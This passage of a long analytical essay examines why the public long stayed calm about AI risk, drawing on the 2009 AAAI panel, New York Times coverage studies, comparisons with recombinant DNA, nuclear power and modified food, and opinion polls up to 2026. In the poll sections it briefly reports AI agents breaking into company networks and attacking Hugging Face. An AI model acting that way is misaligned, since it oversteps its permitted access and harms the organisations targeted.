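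Wiener and Good wrote before the first AI winter, when leading researchers were promising a great deal, so the winters cannot explain the response to them. Simon's optimism did not frighten Burck, who called Simon and his colleagues "optimistic extremists" and sided with Samuel.

### The panel of 2008–09

In 2008 Eric Horvitz, a Microsoft researcher and president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), set up a panel on the long-term future of the field. *One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence* (Horvitz, 2014) describes one group on the near term, one on more speculative long-term outcomes, and one on law and ethics. AAAI also asked the panel to consider whether research guidelines would be valuable and whether policies should constrain what autonomous systems do.

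AAAI's *Asilomar Meeting on Long-Term AI Futures* lists 25 members, with Horvitz and Bart Selman of Cornell University as chairs. The members included Andrew Ng, who later dismissed superintelligence as a remote problem. Nearly all were AI researchers, and the list does not include Vinge, Joy, Bostrom or Yudkowsky. The panel met at Asilomar in California, where biologists had met in 1975, after a public letter in 1974, to discuss the risks of their own experiments.

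In August 2009, the chairs reported in *AAAI Presidential Panel on Long-Term AI Futures* (Horvitz and Selman, 2009) that the group was skeptical overall about an intelligence explosion, a coming singularity and any large-scale loss of control over intelligent systems. The group suggested telling the public how unlikely such radical outcomes were and explaining why scientists felt comfortable. Selman later recalled in *Intelligence Explosion* a general feeling that AI needed careful study but "no high urgency for immediate action". Members found the warnings from outside the field too alarmist.

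A few weeks before the report appeared, the New York Times put the panel on its front page. The newspaper described the computer scientists as "impressed and alarmed" and reported that they were debating whether there should be "limits on research that might lead to loss of human control". The account of the debate was fair, since AAAI had asked the panel to think about guidelines, but "alarmed" is hard to reconcile with the panel's wish to reassure people.

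The panel does not fit well with the explanation that the public stayed calm because experts disagreed. In 2009 the most prominent group of AI researchers to consider the danger mostly agreed that it was small, without having to settle whether machines could be conscious. If the public took its cue from experts, it could have been calm because they seemed to agree.

Selman wrote that five years later a good fraction of AI researchers no longer shared that view, mainly because machines had finally begun to see and hear well.

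### The open letter of 2015

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks, published an open letter whose signers included many AI researchers, Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk. The letter called the potential benefits of AI huge and mentioned the end of disease and poverty. It asked for research on making AI beneficial as well as more capable, and on avoiding "potential pitfalls", but did not call for a ban, a pause or a law. It cited the AAAI panel as a forerunner.

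The letter requested research funding and was milder than the news around it. Hawking had recently warned that full AI could end the human race, which was a more newsworthy claim. A few months after the letter, Fortune suggested that fear of robots might be at its highest since the 1950s.

The New York Times had already introduced another research project in frightening terms. In 2014 Horvitz helped start the One Hundred Year Study, which grew out of the AAAI panel and was meant to examine AI's long-term effects. The newspaper wrote that scientists were increasingly concerned about displaced workers, robotic warfare and "Orwellian surveillance", "among other disastrous effects".

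Some people did want rules by then. Fast and Horvitz cite a 2014 Guardian report of suggestions that governments should regulate AI to prevent existential threats. Joy had called for limits on research in 2000, and Moreno asked for reviews of critical steps in 2019. Most others who wrote about the danger did not ask for restrictions. Wiener's argument would have led readers it persuaded to think harder about machines' purposes, and Good's would have led them to try to build an intelligent machine.

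### Thirty years of the New York Times

Individual headlines can be misleading, so Fast and Horvitz tried to measure coverage as a whole. They collected more than three million New York Times articles from January 1986 to May 2016 and kept every paragraph that contained "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot", just over 8,000 in all.

Three paid online workers read each paragraph and rated how closely it related to AI and how optimistic it was, on five-point scales. They also marked which of a list of hopes and concerns it expressed. They agreed 97% of the time on whether a paragraph was about AI, but only 70% of the time on whether it was optimistic or pessimistic.

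The main findings were:

- Coverage rose sharply from late 2009. In HackerNoon's *Long-term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, a summary of the study, AI's share of all articles in 2016 is more than four times its share in 2009.
- Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by roughly two or three to one over the thirty years.
- Fear of losing control of AI appeared in more than three times as large a share of AI articles in recent years as in the 1980s.
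- Hopes for AI in healthcare and education also grew, while the hope that AI would make work easier became less common.

Fast and Horvitz do not know why coverage rose when it did. The increase followed both the front-page story about the panel and a revival of research on neural networks, the technique behind most current AI.

Fear grew from almost nothing. The workers marked loss of control only 231 times in thirty years of coverage. Some of those marks were probably wrong, because one worker's vote was enough to count. When Fast and Horvitz checked this rule on a different concern, military uses of AI, 81% of the marked paragraphs expressed it. If the same was true of loss of control, the newspaper mentioned it about 187 times, or six times a year. Stricter rules would have missed many real cases, because requiring two votes found only 59% of the paragraphs about military uses.

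Some of the 231 may not have been warnings. The definition of losing control included "Skynet" and "Ex Machina" scenarios, which come from films, so a film review could count. But the search missed articles expressing worry about computers or automation if they didn't use one of the three terms. Wiener himself wrote mostly about "machines" and "automation".

For most of this period, a regular reader of the New York Times would have read about fears of AI occasionally and good news about it much more often. This is consistent with the usefulness explanation but does not establish it. Editors may have printed good news because readers wanted the products, or because companies sent them press releases. The paragraph counts also do not record whose opinions the newspaper printed, so they cannot show whether the optimism came mainly from people with something to sell.

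### Why an archive can be silent

Fast and Horvitz use a newspaper archive as a stand-in for public opinion because no other collection for a general audience goes back so far. But readers may have worried about things that editors chose not to print, and early opinion polls are better evidence of those worries. One national newspaper is also a poor guide to what people read in Ohio, let alone in Japan.

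People can fail to demand limits for reasons other than a lack of alarm. Wiener hoped that labor unions would take up the dangers of automation. In *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics*, an extract published by Radical Notes, he describes union officials as absorbed in disputes about wages and conditions and "totally unprepared" for larger questions about the existence of labor. They had no training for these questions and little time to get any.

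At least one warning went unpublished for more than sixty years. In 1949 an editor at the New York Times asked Wiener to write about the coming machine age. Wiener warned that machines would do what people asked, "not what we ought to ask them to do". According to Freethink, the editor rejected both drafts of the essay and asked for another copy of the first so that he could combine the best parts of each. Wiener thought this would take too much coordination and declined. The newspaper published excerpts in 2013.

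## Comparison with genetic engineering, nuclear power and modified food

The AI researchers who met at Asilomar for the AAAI panel mostly wanted to reassure the public. When biologists met there in 1975, they had already stopped some of their own experiments, although nobody had fallen ill, and the US government issued rules the next year. If biology had something that AI didn't, that difference might explain the lack of public alarm about AI better than the three standard reasons do. Nuclear power and genetically modified food are another test, because both offered benefits and still met fierce opposition.

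### The halt of 1974

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different organisms. They usually put this "recombinant" DNA into *E. coli*, a bacterium that copies it as it multiplies. *E. coli* also lives in the human gut and exchanges genes with other bacteria, including some that cause disease, so a dangerous gene might escape from a laboratory and spread.

The biochemist Paul Berg had given up his own plan to put DNA from a tumor virus into bacteria. Time's *DOOMSDAY* reports that he was "really shocked" to find other scientists planning the same type of experiment. In April 1974 a committee that he chaired met at MIT and decided to ask everyone to stop. Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974), in *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, a letter to the journal Science, made four requests:

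- Scientists everywhere should put off two types of experiment. One gave bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself in bacteria.
- They should think carefully before putting any animal DNA into bacteria.
- The director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research in the United States, should consider setting up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines.
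- Scientists from all over the world should meet early the next year.

The eleven signers admitted that they were worried about "potential rather than demonstrated risk" and that some worthwhile experiments might never happen. Many scientists protested, but according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, everybody observed the halt.

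About 150 scientists and some lawyers met at Asilomar in February 1975. The journalist Michael Rogers, who covered the meeting, remembers bitter arguments because people's careers were at stake. In *We Worried About Human Extinction Before AI*, Rogers (2023) also recalls an unspoken fear that Congress would write much harsher rules if the scientists did not write their own. The scientists approved guidelines on the last day, only hours before the meeting ended.

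The new guidelines let most of the work resume, with precautions that depended on the risk. The *Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* describes four levels of precaution, from wearing laboratory coats and not eating at the bench to working behind airlocks and showering on the way out. The participants also planned to use weakened bacteria that could hardly survive outside a laboratory. They still ruled out a few experiments, such as cloning DNA from highly dangerous germs. They wanted the precautions to be strictest at first and to change as people learned more.

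NIH turned this agreement into official guidelines in 1976. Any research organization that receives federal money still has to follow a version of them.

### Cambridge and the two readings of Asilomar

Some people in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and MIT, were not satisfied with the guidelines. Protesters marched against the research, and the mayor warned of "monsters" and asked whether this was "the answer to Dr. Frankenstein's dream". In 1976 the city council held hearings, asked for a pause in the riskier work, and had a board of residents study that work. The research went ahead the following year under the federal rules and some local ones.

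Admirers of Asilomar say that the experts acted before anyone was hurt. Rogers adds that genetic engineering has caused no disasters in the fifty years since. That is weak evidence that the rules worked, because the experiments may never have been very dangerous. The participants thought future research might show that many of the hazards were "less serious and/or less probable" than they suspected. But they could not have known this in 1974, and a delay of some months to find out was a small sacrifice.

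Critics say the scientists at Asilomar wrote their own rules to keep politicians and the public from writing them. The encyclopedia entry *Asilomar Conference* calls the meeting's broader implications controversial. The critics have a point about the agenda, which dealt with how to keep an organism from escaping. Opponents of genetic engineering also feared a virus designed to kill one racial group, or improvements to a child's intelligence that only the rich could buy. Physical containment addresses neither fear, and biologists have no special authority on who should benefit from their work.

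Both readings can be right, since a small group can handle a technical hazard well while leaving out most of what other people care about. The scientists' warning came before the street protests, so protesters in Cambridge could point to a letter in which leading biologists had called their own experiments potentially hazardous. The AAAI panel, by contrast, offered worried readers reassurance.

### Four advantages the biologists had

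The biologists took about two years to get from a letter to national guidelines. One likely reason is that they could define what they wanted to stop. A scientist could tell from the letter's two descriptions whether her next experiment fit either. Before 2022 nobody had an equally clear description of a dangerous AI experiment. Moreno, who compared AI with closely regulated work on animal brains, never specified his "critical step". Rick Korzekwa, in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?*, points out that people soon notice when someone starts building a nuclear power plant, but a data center training an AI may look much like one updating a search engine.

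The biologists were also a small community, in which a few famous members could persuade almost everyone. Korzekwa gives another example from climate science, where research on geoengineering, or deliberately cooling the planet, was long taboo. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo, the number of papers increased more than twentyfold in two years. By 2022 AI had far too many researchers for a few people to have this kind of influence, and many of them had built careers on the work.

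NIH could also attach conditions to its grants. By 2022 much of the most advanced AI research was in private companies, which did not need the government's money. Rogers thinks this makes AI much harder to regulate than academic biology was.

Finally, people already knew what an infectious disease was, so they could easily imagine the new bacteria causing an epidemic. A machine that outwits its makers was familiar mainly from films.

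These four differences fit the AI of 2015 to 2021 well but earlier AI badly. In the 1960s AI was a small field too, and the US military paid for much of it. Its research agency, DARPA, later ran a ten-year program to develop "machines that think", then dropped it in the early 1990s and moved the money to more practical computing. This public funder had the power to stop research, but nobody used that power to make the machines safer.

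Another difference is that the biologists were frightened by their own experiments, whereas Samuel was not frightened by his checkers program and Good wanted to build an ultraintelligent machine as early as possible. A small community and a powerful funder can quickly turn researchers' alarm into rules, but their presence doesn't explain why the researchers are alarmed.

### Nuclear power was useful too

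*Who Killed Nuclear Energy* describes the optimism about nuclear power in the 1950s and 1960s, when Disney made a television program called "Our Friend the Atom" and Lewis Strauss promised electricity "too cheap to meter". But in the early 1960s, local protests stopped a planned plant at Bodega Bay, near San Francisco. Jeffrey Heninger's *Resisted Technological Temptation* (AI Impacts, 2023) traces what followed.

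Opponents of nuclear power in the United States never won a national ban, but regulators kept adding safety rules, sometimes while a plant was already under construction. Reactors begun in the late 1970s took 2.4 times as long to build as those begun in the 1960s and cost nine times as much. Heninger is unsure whether activists intended this or regulators had no reason to care about cost.

Italy voted against nuclear power in 1987, after the Chernobyl disaster, and closed all four of its plants by 1990. When a later government planned new ones, 94% of voters rejected them. Germany decided to close its plants after the 2011 accident at Fukushima in Japan. By one estimate Heninger cites, closing half of them added $3.4 billion a year in operating costs and climate damage, and air pollution from the replacement power killed 1,100 people a year. The avoided waste and accidents were worth $0.2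 billion.

Heninger thinks people exaggerate the danger of nuclear power, but The New Atlantis' *Democracy and the Nuclear Stalemate* notes that many researchers still consider most plants far from safe. Whoever is right, nuclear power's large benefits did not prevent opposition to it.

The usefulness of nuclear power cannot explain why France and Italy made opposite choices about it, because reactors are useful in both countries. France gets about 70% of its electricity from nuclear power, and its protesters have had much less success than Italy's. The French government adopted its nuclear plan after the 1973 oil crisis without any public or parliamentary debate, which suggests that the way a country makes decisions may matter more than usefulness.

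A defender of the usefulness explanation can reply that people who oppose a nuclear reactor do not have to give anything up, because a lamp works equally well on electricity from coal. Korzekwa makes a related point about companies, which cannot sell the cleaner air that accounts for much of nuclear power's benefit. He considers this kind of uncertainty about who gains the biggest reason to doubt that his cases show people resisting a strong temptation.

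The same problem has returned with AI, as technology firms now support new reactors to power their data centers. The Carnegie Endowment's *The Social Costs of an AI-Led Nuclear Energy Renaissance* (2025) warns that towns may refuse nearby reactors that bring them few of the benefits and all of the risk.

The usefulness explanation therefore needs to be narrower. It can apply only where people benefit from a technology personally, not just as members of society, recognize where the benefit comes from, and have no easy substitute. A chatbot that writes someone's cover letters meets these conditions much better than a nuclear power plant does. Recombinant DNA met none of them in 1974, when it had no practical uses and a halt took nothing away from any customer.

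### Dread

The public feared nuclear power more than technologies that killed far more people. In the late 1970s, psychologists asked members of the League of Women Voters, students, members of a group called the Active Club, and risk experts to rank 30 activities and technologies by risk. *Rating the Risks* reports that the League members and the students ranked nuclear power first. The Active Club members ranked it eighth, and the experts thought it much less risky than the League members and students did.

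The experts' ratings closely followed the number of deaths each activity caused in a year. Other people's ratings were only moderately related to deaths, partly because these people were thinking about disasters. When asked to imagine an especially bad year, almost 40% of them expected nuclear power to kill more than 10,000 people, and over a quarter expected at least 100,000 deaths. An official study had estimated that the worst credible accident would kill 3,300 people, although this counted only prompt deaths.

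All the groups also rated each item on nine qualities, such as whether people chose the risk and whether they dreaded it. Nuclear power was rated at or near the worst extreme on all nine. People saw its dangers as involuntary, unfamiliar, uncontrollable and catastrophic. X-rays also involve radiation, but people found them more familiar and dreaded them less. This fits the narrower version of the usefulness explanation, since a patient usually agrees to an X-ray and benefits from it directly. However, familiarity could explain the difference equally well.

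These results cast some doubt on the idea that a familiar hazard helped the biologists. Unfamiliar risks usually frighten people more than familiar ones. Recombinant DNA may have been especially alarming because it combined an unfamiliar cause with a harm people already dreaded.

A superintelligence that escapes human control would probably score as badly as nuclear power on most of the nine qualities. But before 2022 few people had reason to think of one when they heard "AI". The AI they knew recommended films and recognized faces in photographs. They had chosen to use much of it, and it rarely killed anyone. People may have felt calm about AI because they had these systems in mind, even if they could have dreaded superintelligence.

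### Moral taboo

Scott, Inbar and Rozin (2016), in *Absolute Opposition to Genetically Modified Food*, suggest another reason why benefits may not reassure people. In 2013 they surveyed Americans about genetically modified plants and animals. Of the 803 people whose answers they could classify, 64% were opposed. Among these opponents, 71% agreed that genetic modification "should be prohibited no matter how great the benefits and minor the risks". Those who agreed were more disgusted than other opponents by the thought of someone eating modified food. Opponents of modified food have even resisted golden rice, which scientists designed to prevent vitamin A deficiency in poor countries.

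In *Moral Opposition to Genetically Engineered Food*, Inbar, Scott and Rozin (2025) also found that 81% of opponents in the United States, 87% in Germany and 93% in France rejected such food regardless of its risks and benefits.

Gray and Schein (*No Absolutism Here*, 2016) doubt that people mean this literally. Someone who believes that modified food causes cancer may be unable to imagine a version with great benefits and tiny risks, so she rejects the version she knows. Gray and Schein reanalyzed the 2013 data and found that belief in the risks accounted for about 24% of the variation in support for restrictions, while disgust accounted for about 1%. Perceived risk was even more strongly linked to support for restrictions among the "absolute" opponents than among the others.

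This is good evidence against the idea that absolute opponents ignore harm. However, a person who already dislikes modified food may conclude that it must be dangerous, and a single survey cannot show whether the dislike or the belief in danger came first. Most importantly here, the two sides agree that opponents are not weighing the actual benefits against the actual risks and finding the risks slightly greater.

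Modified food also shows that agreement among experts does not always reassure the public. Scott and colleagues cite a poll in which 88% of scientists, but only 37% of the public, thought it was safe to eat. So even if AI researchers had all agreed with the AAAI panel, the public might not have believed them.

AI has since become taboo for some people. In *The Moralization of Artificial Intelligence*, a minority of participants opposed AI, and most of them said they would still oppose it if it proved beneficial. Gray and Schein's doubts about what people mean by such answers also apply here. Marginal Revolution's *The moralization of artificial intelligence* (2026) quotes a summary of the research, which also covered 69,890 news headlines from 2018 to 2024. The headlines treated AI as a moral issue more than they did modified food or vaccines, and the sharpest increase came within weeks of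 ChatGPT's release in late 2022. This counts against the usefulness explanation, because moral objections spread in the press just as AI became directly useful to millions of people.

Some of the taboo applies only to particular uses. *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), a study of nine countries, finds that people who object on principle to machines that kill without human oversight do not generally oppose military AI. People who saw more risk in AI were more likely to support its military use, perhaps because they did not want a rival to have the more dangerous machines.

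### Technologies that nobody built

Kurzweil and Vinge thought that someone would always develop a profitable technology. The legal scholar Matthijs Maas disputes this in Verfassungsblog's *Paths Untaken* (2022). Most of the 30 or so countries that started or considered a nuclear weapons program gave it up. Edward Teller planned a bomb about 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima, but no one built it. In England, people did not build mechanized sawmills for centuries because many wrongly believed that Parliament had banned them.

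Maas argues that people underestimate how common restraint is because they forget the weapons that were never built. But the sawmills show that restraint need not involve alarm. Many other projects on his list were expensive or inferior to a rival project, and it is often hard to tell whether anyone stopped because of the danger.

He argues that people found it easier to hold back in the past when a technology took a long time to develop and made no money along the way, when one institution controlled it, or when the public disliked it. He considers all three conditions weak or absent in AI. The first is the opposite of the situation Bostrom describes, in which the steps toward AI are profitable.

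Korzekwa also explains why some regulators block useful things. During the covid pandemic, researchers could have tested vaccines faster by deliberately infecting volunteers, which might have saved many thousands of lives. An official who approves such a trial is blamed if a volunteer dies, but nobody blames her if she refuses and people die because the vaccine comes a month later. Before 2022, companies did not need official approval to train a new AI model, so no official could block one out of similar caution.

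### Five cases and too many explanations

| Case | Clear thing to forbid | Small expert community | Funder or regulator with power | Harm people could picture | Benefit users would miss | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA, 1974–76 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Halt, then rules |
| Nuclear power since the 1960s | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Little | Bans in some countries, growth in others |
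| Modified food | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Little | Heavy restrictions in the EU, wide use in the US |
| AI, 1960s–1980s | No | Yes | Yes | Mostly from fiction | Little | No limits on development |
| AI, 2015–2021 | No | No | No | Mostly from fiction | Yes | Almost no limits on development |

The first column fits the results best. All three cases with a clear thing to forbid led to strong limits somewhere, while neither of the AI cases did. But the column on harm fits almost as well, and the table doesn't show which factor mattered more.

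Even a perfect fit would be weak evidence. An irrelevant feature that is equally likely to be present or absent in each case has a 1 in 32 chance of matching all five results. Someone who tried 20 such features would have about a 47% chance of finding at least one perfect match (1 − (31/32)²⁰). The cases are also not independent, since two of them are the same technology, and fear of nuclear weapons probably increased opposition to nuclear power. Anyone who fills in the table already knows the results, which can easily influence what they count as "partly" or "little".

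More cases would help, but AI Impacts' *Incentivized technologies not pursued* lists only three that its researchers have investigated. Maas has collected about 160 candidates and says that many need much more work. Both lists are limited to technologies that people delayed or gave up. To find out whether a clear target or a frightening harm leads to restraint, researchers would need to compare these technologies with others that had the same features but were developed anyway.

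## What the public says in opinion polls

In 1970 Robert Lee reported the results of a 1963 survey, one of the earliest on what ordinary Americans thought about computers. He found two main beliefs, that computers were beneficial tools and that they were awesome thinking machines. The two beliefs were independent, so people who thought computers were useful were no more or less likely than others to be in awe of them.

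If the usefulness explanation is right and benefits calm people, those most convinced that computers are useful should be the least troubled by the idea of a thinking machine. Suppose that out of 100 people, 80 think computers are useful and 40 are in awe of them. About 32 people would hold both views if the two were independent, but only 20 would if believing computers are useful reduced awe as much as possible. Lee's result looks like the independent case.

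It is not a decisive test, because people can be in awe of computers without being alarmed by them. Also, most Americans in 1963 were judging the usefulness of computers without ever having used one.

*A survey of attitudes toward computers*, a later Australian study, describes Lee's respondents as seeing computers "either" as tools or as thinking machines, which loses his main point that the same person could hold both views. The Australian respondents worried a good deal that computers would take jobs, dehumanize people and control their lives. The study warned that if these attitudes were typical elsewhere, they could become a barrier to the widespread use of computers. People later bought computers in enormous numbers anyway, which is easier to understand if the same person can want a machine and worry about it.

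Creative Computing's *Survey of Public Attitudes Toward Computers in Society* (1976) found that about 73% of adults agreed that the computer was a tool and about 37% that computers were dehumanizing. These add up to 110%, so at least one in ten respondents must have agreed with both statements, though a computer magazine may not have reached a typical sample of Americans.

### When Americans became worried

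Comparing polls that asked different questions can give a misleading trend. In August 2023, the polling firm YouGov asked 1,001 Americans about AI for a think tank, the AI Policy Institute. Vox's *What normal Americans — not AI companies — want for AI* reports that 72% of voters wanted to slow AI development and 8% wanted to speed it up. In December 2025, 80% of voters favored a careful approach over rapid development, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. In September 2026, 64% of adults thought AI was developing too fast.

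In these three figures, support for caution rises for two years and then falls sharply in the year when AI agents broke into companies' networks. The fall could easily come from an extra answer choice. Fox News offered voters only two choices, while the 2026 poll also let people answer that the pace was "about right", and 27% did.

Fox News repeated one question and found that the share of voters who were extremely or very worried about AI rose by seven points in two years, to 63% in December 2025. With about 1,000 people in each poll, sampling error would rarely produce a change of more than four or five points, so the rise is probably real. Worry rose by 13 points among voters under 30, but that figure is less precise because it comes from a smaller group.

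Other repeated questions show mixed results. *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology* (Saad, 2026) reports that 27% of workers told the polling company Gallup they worried that technology would make their jobs obsolete, up seven points in a year. But Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 53% of Americans expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March, even though OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face between the two polls. This stability is some evidence against the idea that a visible shock makes people much more worried, but the question was about daily life, and a break-in at a software company affects the daily lives of very few people.

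A survey can also appear to show a rise in fear because it has added a new question. Chapman University in California surveys Americans every year about what they fear. Marketplace's *AI is high on the list of what Americans fear most* (2026) reports that fears about AI reached the top ten for the first time, with harm to the political process in third place and harm to the economy in seventh. But according to the Greek site Gazzetta.gr's *Η τεχνητή νοημοσύνη μπήκε για πρώτη φορά στους 10 μεγαλύτερους φόβους*, this was also the first year the survey asked specifically about such fears, so they could have been just as common the year before.

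The 2023 poll shows that by August of that year, nine months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, most American voters already wanted AI to slow down. Later claims that the public was unconcerned were therefore wrong about stated concern, and could be right only about how prominent the issue was in people's minds or how much they demanded rules.

### What Americans said in autumn 2026

The Associated Press and NORC, a research organization at the University of Chicago, polled Americans on September 24–28, 2026. They found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast and only 8% thought it was developing too slowly. Pointer (2026) reports in *Poll Finds 64 Percent Of Americans Say AI Is Developing Too Fast* that 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought it was too fast, as did 70% of people under 30 and 60% of those aged 60 and over.

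About eight in ten adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same about protecting workers. According to the Los Angeles Times, about half said the same about promoting innovation, and slightly fewer about competing with China. People rated each goal separately and did not have to decide how much innovation to give up for more control, so the answers show which goals they favor most but not what they would give up to achieve them.

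Quinnipiac's poll, released on September 30, asked more directly about danger and about rules:

- 73% were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival", including 38% who were very concerned.
- 52% were more concerned about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% about AI agents doing so on their own.
- 91% thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI, including 74% who thought it very important.
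- 86% wanted companies to have to meet independent safety standards, even if this slowed development. Only 9% were opposed.
- 30% wanted companies to stop developing powerful AI until someone could evaluate its safety, and another 47% wanted them to slow down.

The 38% who were very concerned are a better measure of alarm than the 73%, because a statement that something "could potentially" happen is easy to agree with, and a person who thinks extinction very unlikely can still be "somewhat concerned" about it. Even 38% is a large number for a danger that the AAAI panel of AI researchers had wanted to reassure the public about in 2009. The question did not mention consciousness, so people could answer it without any opinion about whether machines might have experiences.

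CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on interviews with about 2,000 adults in mid-September, likewise found that Americans wanted to slow the development of AI but not stop it. This fits Quinnipiac's results, in which fewer than a third of respondents chose to stop, and only until the machines had been evaluated. Most people in the CBS poll worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but they were more hopeful about scientific advances.

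These polls are strong evidence that people approve of rules in principle, but weaker evidence that they think regulation is urgent. Only 30% wanted a halt, the position closest to demanding action now.

Many Americans also doubted that the government would do what they wanted. In a poll of 2,064 adults in May 2026, CBS News (2026) found that two thirds thought government policy would certainly or probably not ensure that people used AI appropriately. Similarly, 74% of Quinnipiac's respondents had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. These results support the explanation that people feel powerless.

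### Over half of voters, or one in a hundred

Two polls from November 2026 differed widely on how much AI mattered to voters. *Voters fiercely reject data centers* (Nazzaro and Frazin) reports an NBC News exit poll in which 23% of voters called data centers "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called them a "major" factor, for a total of 56%. A week later Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said that AI came last among the things that drove people's votes in his post-election poll, at 1%. *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* (Mills, 2026) quotes his figure without the sample or the exact question, so it is only a rough guide.

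The similar result from CBS News is probably not independent confirmation, because one firm, SSRS, conducted the exit polls for a group of media organizations that included the major television networks (The Standard, *Top takeaways from the US midterm elections*, 2026).

Much of the gap arises because some polls ask people to rate each issue separately, while others ask them to choose one. In the exit poll, nearly 90% of voters called the cost of living crucial or major, and 56% counted AI and data centers as an important factor. At least 45% or so of voters must therefore have given both answers, which is about four in five of those who counted AI and data centers. When a pollster allows only one answer, the result leaves out everyone who puts AI second.

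This does not fully explain the 1% figure. If everyone who called data centers crucial had five crucial issues and picked one at random, 4.6% of voters (23% ÷ 5) would pick AI. Even with ten crucial issues each, 2.3% would. For the figure to fall to 1%, these voters must have picked AI less often than chance would predict. The two polls differ too much for this calculation to be exact, but it suggests that most voters who cared about AI cared more about something else. CBS News (2026) found that majorities of young voters, Latinos and women called the cost of living crucial, while only 23% of all voters said the same of data centers.

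The NBC and Cygnal polls also covered different subjects. The Free Press Journal's *How Backlash Against AI Data Centers Has Swayed The US Midterm Elections* lists the NBC item as "AI and data centers". A voter whose electricity bill had risen because of a nearby data center could call that item crucial, yet not think of her bill when Cygnal asked about AI.

*Americans Oppose AI Data Centers in Their Area* (Jones, 2026) reports a Gallup poll in which seven in ten Americans opposed having an AI data center nearby, including 48% who strongly opposed it. The reasons for opposition are often local. *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (Talking Points Memo, 2026) describes an August survey of 1,000 adults in which people explained their views in their own words. The environment came up in 28% of the answers, quality of life in 15% and utility costs in 10%, while 13%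 expressed a broad distrust of AI and its makers.

Opposition to data centers appears to reflect people's views of AI as well as their concerns about noise and water use. CBS News found that voters who thought AI would do more harm than good opposed data centers in their communities, while those who thought it would help society were more open to them. Someone who already dislikes AI may mention water because a town council can act on that objection.

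### Why a common fear decides few votes

AI's harm to politics came third in Chapman's April ranking of fears, but AI came last in Cygnal's ranking of reasons for voting in November. One likely reason is that people fear many things they do not expect an election to change. In the Chapman survey, 51.9% of adults were afraid or very afraid that AI would harm the political process, and 51.8% that someone they loved would become seriously ill, a fear that probably decides few people's votes.

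Voters can hardly choose between candidates on AI if they see no difference between them on it. In the Associated Press poll, 23% of adults trusted Democrats more on AI and 21% trusted Republicans more. Another 39% trusted neither party and nearly 20% trusted both equally, so almost six in ten saw no difference. Someone in this group could consider AI the most important issue and still have to decide her vote on something else. Asking what drove her vote would therefore underestimate how much she cares about AI.

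Data centers again look different, because many Democratic candidates campaigned against them. In the August survey, 48% of people who opposed data centers planned to vote for a Democrat for the House and 25% for a Republican. Opposition still predicted support for Democrats after the researchers accounted for party, ideology and demographic characteristics. This is consistent with the issue changing votes, though people who had already decided to vote for a Democrat may have adopted the candidate's view of data centers.

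Buchanan's other finding fits this account. When he asked which industries Democrats should crack down on after the election, people named AI companies and data centers alongside health insurers and drug companies. They did not have to rank a crackdown above the price of groceries or work out which party would carry it out. Many people who want an industry regulated will tell a pollster so but will not change their vote over it.

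An issue like AI is even less likely to come up in answers to Gallup's best-known question, which asks people to name the country's most important problem without giving them a list. GZERO Media's *Terrorism fades as Americans' top concern* (2026) reports that 46% named terrorism in the month after the attacks of September 11, 2001. In August 2026 fewer than 1% did. Many of the rest would presumably still call terrorism a very serious problem if asked about it. An open question measures what is on people's minds that week, and a shocking event can lead nearly half of them to name the same problem.

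This gives some support to the gradualness explanation, but only as a reason the danger isn't the first thing people think of. A danger that grows slowly may still frighten most people. The crowding-out explanation predicts the same result, though, and in 2026 voters had a war with Iran and high fuel prices to think about.

### Do people who use AI worry less?

If AI's usefulness keeps people calm, people who use it should be calmer than people who don't. The Chapman survey weakly supports this. Among people who used AI at least once a week, 46% feared that it would harm the political process, compared with 55% of people who never used it.

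As Marketplace points out, familiarity with AI could build trust, or people who like technology could be more willing to try it. Weekly users may also differ from non-users in age, income and education, so the difference in their views might not come from using AI at all.

Even if using AI does calm people, it cannot explain much. If every American became a weekly user and felt as weekly users do now, the share who feared for the political process would fall only from 51.9% to about 46%. In the Fox News poll, the share of voters who used AI at least monthly rose by six points in the second half of 2025. If each new user became nine points less likely to worry, worry in the whole electorate would fall by about half a point. But worry had risen by seven points over two years, so something was raising it much faster than use could reduce it.

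Young people seem to be another counterexample. Voters under 30 were three times as likely as those over 64 to use AI monthly, yet in September people under 30 were more likely than older people to say that it was developing too fast. This does not settle the matter, because users could be calmer than non-users at every age. A made-up example shows how:

| | Share who use AI | Users who say "too fast" | Non-users who say "too fast" | Everyone in the age group |
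|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 30 | 80% | 66% | 86% | 70% |
| 60 and over | 25% | 51% | 63% | 60% |

In both age groups, people who use AI are calmer than those who don't, but the younger group, which has more users, is more worried. This could happen if young people had another reason to worry, such as looking for a first job. Andrew Mamo, a communications adviser who worked on campaigns in Michigan, told Newsweek that younger union members there worried about what AI would do to the careers they were just starting. To test this explanation properly, a pollster would have to compare users and non-users of the same age with similar jobs.

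Using AI also doesn't always mean benefiting from it. An office worker whose manager makes her use a chatbot counts as a weekly user, even if she thinks it wastes her time. And some people who benefit are still worried. Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told the Associated Press that she regularly used AI to create assignments and help with tests. But she was deeply concerned about its effects on children and frustrated that the president opposed regulating it.

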